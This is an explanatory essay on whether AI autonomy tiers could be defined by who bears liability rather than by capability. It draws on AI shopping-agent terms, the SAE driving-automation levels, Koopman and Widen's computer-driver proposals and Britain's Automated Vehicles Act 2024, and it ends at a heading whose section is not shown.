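# Classifying AI Autonomy by Who Bears Liability Rather Than by Capability

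## What an autonomy tier is and what liability is

An autonomy tier is a category in a graded scale that sorts machines by how far they act without a person directing, approving or monitoring them. Engineers have drawn up such scales for cars, and researchers have proposed others for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software with little human oversight. Most of the scales sort systems by what they can do or by how much a person supervises them. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. Lawmakers normally add liability rules after someone else has drawn up the scale. They could instead sort AI agents by who is liable for what the agents do. Judging that idea requires separating how capable a system was from who pays when it goes wrong, because people easily confuse the two.

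### One mistaken purchase

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The user had authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so the unwanted holiday involves no theft and no breach by a seller.

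An engineer could measure this agent's capability by running it on a thousand holiday requests and counting how often it gets the weekend right. A success rate of, say, 99% would be useful to know before handing over a credit card, but it wouldn't establish who must pay for these particular flights. Wagman lists five candidates: the user, for being vague; the company behind the model that misunderstood the request; the merchant, if its own agent talked the user's agent into a worse deal; the platform that ranked the options; and the firm that processed the payment. In Wagman's view, no current rule determines which of them is liable.

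The test result might still matter in court. A developer looks careless if it knew its agent got the weekend wrong a third of the time and advertised it as reliable anyway. The error rate is then evidence about the developer's conduct, and the court still needs a rule that makes a careless party liable for damages.

Companies, meanwhile, are settling the second question without waiting for the first. Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankerna* that customers of the American bank Wells Fargo have been responsible since 24 November 2026 for what outside AI agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) treats anything an approved shopping agent does within the permissions a customer has granted as the customer's own act. This rule applies to every approved agent, regardless of how well it performs.

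Aviation shows that capability can rise for a century with very little change in who is liable. Autopilots can now take off, navigate and land with minimal human input. Yet in the United States, when an autopilot has caused an accident, the airline has paid, and the autopilot's maker hardly ever has. One reason is that pilots have a duty to watch the system and override it when necessary.

### Five things a tier can sort by

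Every scale needs a sorting principle, and there are at least five to choose from. The holiday agent could land somewhere different under each.

1. Capability is what tests show a system can do, whatever anyone permits it to do. An agent that reliably plans a two-week trip across four countries ranks above one that can only find a flight.
2. Division of roles is a matter of who does which part of the job. The SAE levels of driving automation work this way: they turn on whether the person or the system steers, watches the road and deals with trouble. In the holiday case the user sets the budget and the agent does the choosing.
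3. Permission is what somebody has allowed the system to do. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, its agents could pay merchants, but only after the user approved each purchase. If OpenAI dropped the approval step tomorrow, the same model would climb a permission scale overnight without having become any cleverer.
4. Risk of harm combines how bad the damage could be with how likely it is. A model that books hotels sits low on such a scale, and the same model setting drug doses sits high.
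5. Liability is a matter of who answers for the system's acts. The holiday agent belongs in one tier if its developer has promised to cover bad bookings, and in another if the loss stays with the user.

These principles often give similar rankings, because a more capable agent tends to get more permissions, and more permissions mean more ways to do damage. But they can differ, as permission and liability do in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed records of what a user asked for and approved. In a dispute, these records can show what information each participant received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), but they don't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. The record of what the user permitted can be complete even though no one has agreed to bear the loss.

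"Autonomous" can mean that a system acts without supervision or that its makers can't fully predict it, so two people can agree that an agent is highly autonomous and have different facts in mind. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses a deliberately unphilosophical definition, under which a system is autonomous if its developers and deployers (the organisations that use it in their own business) have not entirely fixed its behaviour in advance. A spam filter meets this definition because it forms its own rules from examples of junk mail. Lawyers tend to worry about unpredictability because it makes it harder to connect a harm to anybody's decision.

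### The kinds of liability

Most of the relevant law is old and has nothing to do with computers. The example of a parcel van hitting a pedestrian illustrates nearly all of it.

A pedestrian hit by a driver who was reading a text message can sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. She has to prove that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In American law, for example, a construction firm that cracks a neighbour's walls by blasting rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage, however carefully it worked.

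Product liability falls on those who make or sell defective goods, so if the van's brakes failed, the pedestrian may have a claim against the manufacturer. American courts distinguish a manufacturing defect, where this van has a flaw the others lack, from a design defect, where every van has bad brakes because the design was bad. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while a design claim usually requires arguing about whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is close to arguing about negligence. Herbosch concedes that AI fits this distinction badly, and proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under the ordinary rule for such defects, a developer could then owe compensation for poor data without anyone showing that it had been careless.

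Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. A parcel company pays for its driver's carelessness on his round even if it trained and supervised him properly. An AI agent can't simply take the employee's place in this rule, because it isn't a person in law and has no duty of its own to breach. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) notes that some commentators have proposed treating AI systems as legal agents of whoever controls them. Target already guards against this argument in its terms, under which a customer who authorises a shopping agent doesn't thereby make that agent an "employee, partner, or representative of Target".

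Suppose the pedestrian had stepped into the road while looking at her own phone. She would then share the fault, and in most American states a court that put a quarter of the blame on her would cut her compensation by a quarter. The user who told the agent "somewhere nice, in June" might also have their compensation reduced, because the instruction was vague.

Indemnity and insurance can change who ends up paying after liability has been decided. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. For example, the shop whose parcels were in the van may have a contract under which the parcel company repays anything the shop has to pay out. An insurer takes on the loss in return for a premium and spreads it over many customers. The parcel company remains liable even if its insurer pays, and its premium will probably rise when the policy is renewed.

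The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more for AI than for vans. Li and colleagues judge liability rules by how well the rules deter accidents and how well they allocate the remaining risk. They note that opaque systems can increase the number of accidents in which every party behaved properly. Under a negligence rule, the victim bears those losses because no one was careless. Under strict liability, the developer or operator bears them, and so has a reason to consider whether to run the system at all, as well as how carefully to run it.

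Negligence and product liability help the family with the wrong flights less than one might hope, because they developed around injured bodies and damaged property, and courts are generally reluctant to apply them to purely financial losses. A case like this one therefore depends mostly on the contracts, which is why the small print at banks and shops matters so much. But the law limits what that small print can do. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which in some circumstances lets people get out of a contract made by mistake if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. Companies cannot avoid this rule by writing that the consumer alone is liable for the system's errors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

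Everything so far concerns civil liability, where the victim gets compensation. Criminal responsibility is separate. The state may prosecute the van driver for dangerous driving, but the punishment doesn't cover the pedestrian's medical bills. Serious crimes usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, which is a problem when an AI was driving, because the law doesn't recognise it as having a mind. There is also regulatory responsibility, under which an authority can fine the parcel company or take away its licence, sometimes before anybody has been hurt. The separation matters because a company can agree to pay someone else's damages but can't serve their prison sentence. Britain needed an Act of Parliament to relieve the person in the driver's seat of criminal responsibility for how a self-driving car drives.

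### Attached to a tier, or defining it

A scale of autonomy can involve liability in two ways. Liability is attached to a tier when the tier is based on something else, such as capability, role or risk, and the law then determines who is liable for the systems in it. A tier is defined by liability when a system belongs to it because a named party has accepted, or been given, responsibility for what the system does.

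A simple check tells them apart. Strike out the liability rule and see whether the category survives.

The European Parliament's 2020 proposal on civil liability for AI, which Li and colleagues analyse, would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and operators of all other AI systems liable only for fault. This is a clear case of attachment, because the same systems would still be classed as high-risk if the liability rules were removed.

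The closest thing to a liability-defined tier in the market for shopping agents is a promise by American Express, the card company. It announced in April 2026 that it would cover erroneous purchases by registered AI agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* gives the conditions. The agent must be registered with the company and must send it a statement of what the cardholder wanted, authenticated by the cardholder. If the purchase deviates from that statement, American Express covers the charge, once the customer has tried to return the goods where possible. Protected purchases exist only because of the promise to pay, but registered agents would exist without it, so liability only partly defines this tier. The company decides which agents to register on other grounds, and only then accepts the cost of their mistakes.

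The same distinction applies to a precedent people cite for settling liability in advance. Wagman points to the card industry's switch to chips, when the networks made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade. But the networks assigned those losses based on a technical fact, such as whether a shop had a chip reader. The precedent therefore supports clear rules about who pays, but it doesn't show that anyone should define the categories themselves by who pays.

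### Why define a tier by liability at all

The main attraction of classifying autonomy by liability is that outsiders can check who has accepted it. A customer, a regulator or a rival's lawyer can read a written promise to pay and see who made it and what it leaves out. Claims about capability are hard to verify and go out of date with each new version, and the developer usually knows best whether they're true.

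The promise is also more expensive for some developers than for others. Suppose a mistaken purchase costs $200 on average (the figures are invented). A developer whose agent errs once in a thousand purchases can promise to cover every mistake at an expected cost of 20 cents a purchase. For a developer whose agent errs once in twenty, the same promise costs $10 a purchase. If both know their own error rates, the second will be slower to make the promise, and customers can treat its absence as evidence of a higher error rate, which they wouldn't learn from the developer's advertising.

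Naming a liable party also tells the victim whom to pursue, and that party gains from every error it prevents. Wagman adds that if people can assign a risk, they can also price and insure it. Without a settled rule, the firms writing the technical standards for agent payments have little reason to supply one, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

The value of the promise depends on its terms. American Express limits its protection to US credit cards, reserves the right to change the conditions at any time, and warns that claims may fail if the customer's request was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". The family whose flights were booked for the wrong weekend would have a decent claim if the authenticated request included the dates. A claim over the hotel 40 minutes from the beach would be much harder if they had asked only for a nice one. A promise from a company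 with no assets or insurance is worth even less, however generous the wording. There is also little experience with such promises. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* still described American Express in November 2026 as the only credit card provider offering this protection.

### The circularity objection

Suppose a statute puts an agent in the top tier if its developer is liable for what it does. If the agent ruins a family's holiday and the family sues the developer, the judge can't use the tier to decide whether the developer is liable, because the judge would have to settle that question first to know the agent's tier.

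Courts need a ground for assigning liability other than the tier itself. They might ask whether the developer controlled the agent's behaviour, was careless, or sold something defective. The ground might also be economic. Li and colleagues recount that an expert group advising the European Commission concluded in 2019 that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them, or insure against them, at the lowest cost. Herbosch also considers degrees of control, and contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI. But if a court relies on a ground like control, an objector can say that control is what determines the tier. The liability tier would then be a tier based on the division of roles, with financial responsibility attached.

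When a company has voluntarily promised to pay, the promise itself is the ground for holding it liable, and courts can enforce it without first needing a theory of who controlled what. But contracts mostly bind and protect the people who made them, and Li and colleagues point out that victims of AI are sometimes strangers who have no contract with any of the firms involved. A legislature can fill that gap by naming a responsible party in a statute, which gives the judge a ground for holding that party liable. The legislature still needs a reason to pick that party over the others, and the obvious reasons are again control and cost.

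Liability may also not track autonomy. Many manufacturers will pay for the damage if their toaster starts a fire, but that doesn't make the toaster autonomous. And an extremely capable agent for which no one has accepted responsibility would rank at the bottom of a scale based only on liability, alongside a spam filter. So a workable tier probably needs a second condition, such as that the system was acting without supervision when the harm occurred. How much liability then adds to the classification is partly an empirical question. If companies accept liability only where they already have full control, sorting by liability will reproduce a ranking that was already available. Sorting by liability is useful if a developer's willingness to pay reveals something that the capability tests and the division of roles missed, or if having to pay changes what the developer builds.

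## The SAE levels of driving automation

The best-known scale of machine autonomy is the one engineers use for cars. SAE International, which writes technical standards for the vehicle industry, first published it in January 2014 as J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). SAE wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose edition has the same title and is due for revision.

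SAE took most of the scale from *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, a report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. SAE added Level 5 and attached no legal consequences to any level. It describes its levels as "technical rather than legal" and warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may mean something different in law.

### The driving task and who does it

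SAE International begins by defining the dynamic driving task as everything a person or system must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn and signals. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or departure time.

Fallback is the response when the system can't continue driving, either because something has broken or because the car is leaving the conditions it was built for. Someone may take over, or the car may come to a stable stop, preferably off the road with its hazard lights on. SAE treats fallback as a separate function because a system can be good at ordinary driving and still be unable to respond when its radar fails.

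A driving automation system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. These can include road types, speeds, weather and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

The levels then follow from who does each part of the job.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions | Person in the driver's seat |
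|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Person | Limited | "Fallback-ready user" |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage | Passenger |

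Only sustained automation counts toward an SAE level. A car with only automatic emergency braking is at Level 0, because the system intervenes briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control does react to that car, so it is Level 1.

The main divide is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may do all the steering and braking, but the person still has to watch the road. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

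Each level describes a feature, and one car may have features at different levels. Someone could drive to the motorway at Level 0, switch on a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam, and leave the car to park itself at Level 4. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would hide the fact that a person was driving for much of the trip.

### A higher level isn't a better car

According to SAE International, the numbered levels name different divisions of work and don't rank systems by quality, so Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3 or necessarily more sophisticated. For example, driverless airport shuttles have run on enclosed courses for decades, and they count as Level 4 because nobody on board has to do anything. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, but driving on open roads in mixed traffic and rain is a much harder technical problem.

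A level means little without the operational design domain. SAE concedes that its levels combine two separate matters, who does the driving and under what conditions. It also notes that a manufacturer may narrow the conditions for business reasons, including its risk management strategy. A firm worried about lawsuits could restrict a Level 4 feature to dry motorways even if it could handle rain, and the feature would still be Level 4.

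A buyer cannot learn from a feature's SAE level how often it crashes, because J3016 has no performance requirements. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, points out in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) that SAE leaves safety outside the document's scope. In a 2022 essay, he argued that no government should write the levels into safety regulations, partly because a manufacturer can sell a Level 2 feature for divided highways and let the driver switch it on anywhere. The Law Commissions that prepared Britain's self-driving legislation also declined to base it on the SAE levels.

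Koopman also thinks that better automation can make a supervised car more dangerous. Drivers stay alert when the car makes a mistake every few minutes, but if it makes one every few months, their attention drifts and they aren't ready when it happens. This is plausible, but he illustrates it with a conceptual graph rather than measurements. He acknowledges that nobody can calculate reliable crash rates from the US government's public crash reports, because manufacturers don't have to report how many miles their cars drove.

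### The manufacturer chooses the level

An independent laboratory could let a car drive itself for a thousand miles without touching the wheel and still not know the feature's level. It might be a Level 4 feature, or a very good Level 2 feature whose manufacturer expects the driver to watch the road throughout.

SAE International states in section 8.2 of its standard that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. A level expresses design intent, meaning the manufacturer's statement of what it built the feature to do and what it left to the person, so the instructions to the user help to determine the level. The AVR Consortium, an industry research group, found the same limit when it developed a method for classifying features. Its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that correct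 classification would require the manufacturer's own description of proper use.

Some of the consequences are odd. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving remains the fallback-ready user, because that is still her role even though she has stopped performing it. A Level 5 car doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it reaches a road it can't handle. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 is Level 4 during road tests, even with a test driver ready to take over.

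Manufacturers can't truthfully choose any level they like. If a feature sometimes relies on a remote employee to perform the fallback, it isn't Level 4, and an outsider who learns about the employee can say so. It is harder to catch a manufacturer that chooses too low a level. The levels set minimum capabilities but no maximum, so a feature that could drive without supervision may still be Level 2 if its manufacturer tells the driver to supervise. SAE would consider that classification wrong if the manufacturer intended a Level 4 product, but the evidence of its intention is mostly inside the company. Critics make roughly this complaint about Tesla, which classifies its city-driving software as Level 2.

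American regulators adopted self-assignment in September 2016. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replaced its own definitions with SAE's, which it summarised as "who does what, when". It expected manufacturers to classify their own systems. *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, in the trade publication Mobility Engineering Technology, quotes the clause that made manufacturers responsible for determining the level. NHTSA would review the choice and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed.

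The 2016 document was guidance, so manufacturers could ignore it without breaking any rule. The Department of Transportation replaced it a year later, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. Dept. of Transportation Issues New Autonomous-Vehicle Guidelines*. The replacement, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems*, offered voluntary guidance for Levels 3 to 5, so it didn't cover a feature that a company called Level 2.

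The six SAE levels are defined without reference to liability, and the manufacturer chooses which level to assign to its system. This creates a problem for any legislature that wants to attach liability to the levels. If a statute made manufacturers pay for crashes at Level 3 and above, for instance, a manufacturer would be deciding whether to pay when it chose the level.

### One handover, second by second

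The division of roles is hardest for users at Level 3, where they don't have to watch the road but must respond when the system alerts them. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which it compares to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. A Level 3 user must be awake, qualified to drive and able to take over.

One of SAE's examples is a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams and comes upon a crash scene it can't handle. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h, or about 17 metres a second, and the woman in the driver's seat is answering email. The timings that follow are invented, because SAE requires only that the system keep driving for "at least several seconds" after its alert.

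Thirty seconds before the alert, the system is performing the entire driving task. If her car hits the one in front at that point, the woman has done nothing that SAE's description of her role forbids. It would be strange to call her careless for not watching, but the standard doesn't determine whether she is liable, because its roles are purely technical.

At zero seconds, the system detects the crash scene and sounds the alert, which SAE calls a request to intervene. The system is still driving and may be slowing down. The woman is now expected to respond to the request, but she is not yet the driver.

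Suppose the driver looks up two seconds after the system asks her to take over, and the car then hits a traffic cone or a police officer. The system was still driving at impact. The manufacturer might argue that she should have reacted faster, and she might reply that the alert came too late. SAE requires only that both the request and the response be "timely", so both sides can cite the standard.

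At five seconds she takes the wheel and brakes. A Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user asks, so she is now the driver and has had at most five seconds to take in the scene. If she swerves into a lane she wrongly believes is empty, the human driver has made the mistake. But the system put her in that position, and a court might reasonably ask how much warning it gave. Koopman thinks that people may need 10 seconds, 30 seconds or sometimes longer to re-engage with driving. At a steady 60 km/h, a car travels about 170 metres in 10 seconds and 500 metres in 30.

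Suppose the user of a Level 3 car never responds to a request to take over. After ten seconds the automated driving system disengages, and a separate function stops the car in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. SAE calls this function a failure mitigation strategy and places it outside the taxonomy. A lorry then hits the car from behind. The user failed in her role, the automated driving system had disengaged, and the manufacturer designed a car that stops in a live lane. All three facts bear on who should pay, but the car's SAE level does not determine who that is.

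The user may also have to respond without an alert. SAE expects her to do so if a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, because anyone would feel that, but doesn't expect her to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. The one-page chart that SAE International (2021) produced for general readers summarises the user's duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive", which is easy to remember but omits failures that come without a request, such as a burst tyre.

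The more worrying case is a system that doesn't recognise the crash scene and so doesn't call for help. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman consider a car that, without issuing a takeover request, runs a red light and causes a fatal crash, or speeds by enough to constitute a felony. A human driver who did this could face prosecution. Widen and Koopman argue that such cases disprove the industry's repeated claim that existing law is sufficient.

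According to Koopman, a safe Level 3 feature must recognise, with essentially perfect reliability, when it needs a person. It must keep the car safe until that person has had time to respond, which he admits pushes it towards a modest Level 4. It must also be wholly responsible for safety whenever it is on. He writes that "it wasn't really Level 3" if anyone ever blames the driver for a crash that happened during that time.

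That last condition goes far beyond J3016, which classifies a feature as Level 3 based on what its maker designed it to do. Koopman also considers who gets the blame, which comes close to defining the tier by liability. Few manufacturers have been willing to sell Level 3 products on those terms, and some that did have since withdrawn them.

### Modes that name the responsible driver

Koopman would replace the levels with four modes, defined by what the person has to do and what she is responsible for: assistive, supervised, autonomous and testing. In assistive mode she drives with some help, and is as responsible as she would be in an ordinary car. In supervised mode, which starts at about SAE Level 2, the car controls steering and speed while she watches and steps in when necessary, so responsibility is shared. In autonomous mode she isn't driving, so she has no duty to drive safely. Testing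 mode is for trained drivers monitoring unfinished systems, and the company running the test is responsible for how the car drives.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose much the same scheme for state law, using "conventional" instead of "assistive". As Koopman explains in the video *Defining a Computer Driver for Automated Vehicle Accountability* (2023), the aim is to make explicit whether the human or the computer has the duty of care at any time. The scheme has no separate mode for Level 3. The car is in one mode or another, and transition rules determine when responsibility moves from the machine to the person.

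The computer can have a duty only through a legal fiction. Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* proposes that courts treat the automation as a "Computer Driver" that is negligent if it drives less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. Because software has no money, the manufacturer pays. The 2024 version contains draft definitions that a legislature could adopt.

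A pedestrian would find this much easier than suing over a defective product. She could show that the car ran a red light when any careful driver would have stopped, and she wouldn't need experts to find the software fault or propose a better design. The fiction also has a constitutional advantage in the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) worry that liability could shift from the states to the federal government once equipment replaces the driver. Calling the equipment a driver keeps liability with the states.

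Under the rule, if a careful human would have braked in time, a manufacturer couldn't defend itself by showing that its cars crash far less often than people do. A pedestrian would recover nothing in negligence if an attentive human would also have hit her, even if a computer could have done better.

The supervised mode is the hardest part, because the manufacturer has deliberately left some of the work to the driver. Koopman uses the term "moral crumple zone" for designs in which a human absorbs the blame for the machine's failure, as a car's bodywork absorbs an impact. In response, Widen and Koopman specify when the driver has been contributorily negligent, meaning that her own carelessness helped cause the harm. They worry that manufacturers could otherwise use the complexity of human-machine interaction to avoid liability, leaving deserving victims without compensation. Their approach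 depends particularly on the car monitoring the driver's attention effectively and on the driver intervening when she could reasonably be expected to know that she should.

Rules of this kind would handle the traffic jam better than the SAE levels do. Before the alert, the computer driver has the duty of care. Two seconds after it, the woman has hardly had time to respond, so it would be hard to call her negligent. If she ignores a clear alert for a minute, her own carelessness starts to count against her. People would still argue about the time in between, but the court would at least know that it had to decide whether she was negligent.

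The modes are still defined by the division of roles. Without the liability rules, a car that nobody has to supervise would remain a recognisable category, much as Level 4 is. The rules add liability to these modes, though they link the two far more tightly than anything in J3016 does. A manufacturer that didn't want the duties of the autonomous mode could still sell its product as a supervised one. The rules make this less attractive, because the computer driver can be negligent even while a person supervises it.

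Koopman's proposal for a "Level 2+" would remove part of this problem. SAE forbids fractional or qualified levels, but the industry uses the term anyway, and he wants to define it as a Level 2 feature that can also turn at an intersection or take an exit or entrance ramp. Regulators would then treat it like Level 3, whatever the manufacturer had told the driver to do. He accepts that someone would have to define "roadway" carefully. Still, an inspector could check the criterion by driving the car for an afternoon, whereas nobody can check design intent that way. But the criterion tests capability, so a legislature would still have to decide who pays when the car turns into oncoming traffic.

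## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car will count as self-driving only if a government minister accepts that it can drive itself safely and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. In 2018, the UK government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, to review the rules for automated vehicles. They made 75 recommendations in January 2022, and Parliament passed the Act in May 2024. Its central parts were still not in force in mid-2026, so analysis of the Act relies largely on its text.

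### A threshold instead of a level

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains the SAE levels and uses much of SAE's vocabulary, but does not use any of the levels as its legal test. According to its overview, regulators should authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it is safe even when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. A feature that steers for hours without a mistake can still fail this test if it is safe only because somebody is watching. "Hands off, eyes on" features should fail for this reason, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*.

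The British threshold is stricter than SAE's Level 3 in one respect. SAE expects a Level 3 user to react to a burst tyre without an alert. The Law Commissions thought this unrealistic for someone who isn't paying attention to the road, and they doubted that a person listening to loud music would hear an ambulance. After considering a German rule about "obvious circumstances" and French and Australian approaches to emergency vehicles, they concluded that the person should have no duty to respond unless the car asks. They also concluded that a car shouldn't be authorised if it can't recognise a problem beyond its abilities and ask for help. A feature could therefore meet SAE's definition of Level 3 and still fail the British test.

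The Commissions were less sure how safe a self-driving car ought to be. Everyone they consulted agreed that it should be safer than human drivers, but some wanted a small improvement soon and others thought the public would accept only a large one. The Commissions called this a political question and left it to ministers. Parliament then set a minimum in the 2024 Act, which requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

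### How a car becomes self-driving in law

Section 1 of the 2024 Act sets a two-part test for self-driving. The vehicle must be designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

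The first part resembles the design intent that determines an SAE level, but the second has no counterpart in J3016. It requires the Secretary of State for Transport to judge whether the vehicle can do what its maker intends in particular places and circumstances, so the same car might pass for motorways but fail for city streets.

If the minister authorises the vehicle, the authorisation must identify each self-driving feature, where it may operate, and whether it needs a person in charge. It must also specify how the feature is engaged and disengaged. In any later dispute about whether the car or the person was driving, a court will have to use that definition.

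The minister must also make rules to ensure that every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, a company that answers for the vehicle's driving. The Law Commissions expected this to be the manufacturer or software developer that put the vehicle forward. The company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The rules must aim to ensure that it is reputable, competent and financially sound, which addresses the risk of a company accepting responsibility without the money to back it. An authorisation takes effect only once the minister has entered it in a public register, which names the company. If the company goes out of business, the minister can withdraw the authorisation without the usual notice.

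The company's exposure is mainly regulatory. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, with the feature engaged, it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. The minister can then order the company to make changes, impose a financial penalty, or suspend the authorisation. The minister can also make the company compensate road users for loss, damage, or "inconvenience or annoyance".

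The Law Commissions preferred these sanctions to prosecutions because they wanted companies to learn from mistakes without looking for someone to blame. They reserved criminal penalties mainly for dishonesty. A company commits an offence if it gives the minister false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The individual it nominated to be responsible for that information can also commit an offence. If the false or missing information concealed a risk that later killed or seriously injured someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years.

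If Widen and Koopman's Level 3 car were authorised in Britain and ran its fatal red light there with the feature engaged, the person in the seat couldn't be prosecuted for the driving. The company would probably face only a penalty notice, unless it had lied or broken some other criminal law. A family that has seen human drivers go to prison for the same thing may find that inadequate. The Commissions' trade-off makes sense if companies report faults more candidly when they don't fear prosecution, which is plausible but which no British regulator has yet been able to observe.

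### The person in the seat

The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when a suitable authorised feature is engaged and she is in a position to take control but isn't controlling the car. Under section 47 of the 2024 Act, she then commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. This immunity covers offences from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving.

The traffic jam example, which was so awkward for SAE's Level 3, is clearer under these rules. When the car meets the crash scene while the woman is answering email, it issues a "transition demand", an instruction to take control by the end of a fixed period. The period in this example is ten seconds, an invented figure, since the Act requires only enough time to prepare and take over.

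Before the demand she is immune, so if the car hits the one in front, she hasn't committed a driving offence. She may have committed a different offence by holding her phone, because the ban on using a phone at the wheel still applies to her.

If the car hits a police officer two seconds after the transition demand, the user-in-charge is still immune, because the transition period hasn't ended and the rules must require the car to keep driving safely and legally until then. Nobody has to decide whether the user's response was "timely", as they would under SAE's wording.

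At five seconds she takes the wheel and becomes the driver. She might then commit what looks like an offence because of the position the car has put her in, such as hitting a barrier it was already heading towards. The immunity still protects her if, since taking over, she has driven as well as a careful and competent driver would have. Swerving into an occupied lane without looking probably wouldn't meet that standard.

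If a car gives its user ten seconds to take over and she does nothing, she loses her immunity even though she never touched the wheel. But the car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and she regains the immunity if the offence results from its failure to do so. If the car stops in a live lane and a lorry runs into it, her immunity therefore depends on whether stopping there was good enough under the detailed rules, which ministers haven't finished writing.

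A driver claiming immunity would have to prove in court that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period hadn't expired. She would presumably need the car's data to prove this. She generally keeps her immunity if she switches the feature on somewhere it isn't authorised to operate, unless she tampered with the equipment to make that possible or knew that someone else had. She also keeps it if the minister has suspended the authorisation and she couldn't reasonably have known.

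For everything else she is still legally the driver. She must be fit and qualified to drive, carry insurance, secure the load and make sure that children wear seat belts. She can't use the immunity to avoid a toll or a fine for leaving the car badly parked. The 2024 Act also creates an offence of using an automated vehicle in an obviously dangerous state, so she can be prosecuted if she sets off with brakes that she should have known were failing. If somebody dies, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

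### When nobody is in charge

Some features will work with no responsible person in the car. Everyone on board is then a passenger, with none of a user-in-charge's duties. The authorised company is still responsible for the driving, and a second organisation, a licensed operator, oversees the journey. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, such as a breakdown or a car that has stopped because its software can't determine how to proceed.

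The Law Commissions expected the operator's staff to respond from a remote centre when a vehicle raised an alert, not to watch the road continuously. They had doubts about how well this would work, because people find it hard to judge distance from a flat screen and remote staff had reported boredom and motion sickness. An operator would therefore have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, showing how it would handle these difficulties.

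One company can hold both roles. If two companies share the work, each has an incentive to blame the other, which Parliament partly anticipated. The minister can't penalise the self-driving company for an infraction caused wholly by the operator's failure to follow its licensing rules. If the software contributed at all, the self-driving company can still be penalised.

Running a car on the road with nobody able to take control will be a crime unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. Causing a death that way carries up to life imprisonment. A company can therefore avoid the duties of a self-driving entity only by keeping a person at the controls. For a taxi firm, that means paying a driver, which is most of the cost it hoped to save through automation.

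### The insurer pays first

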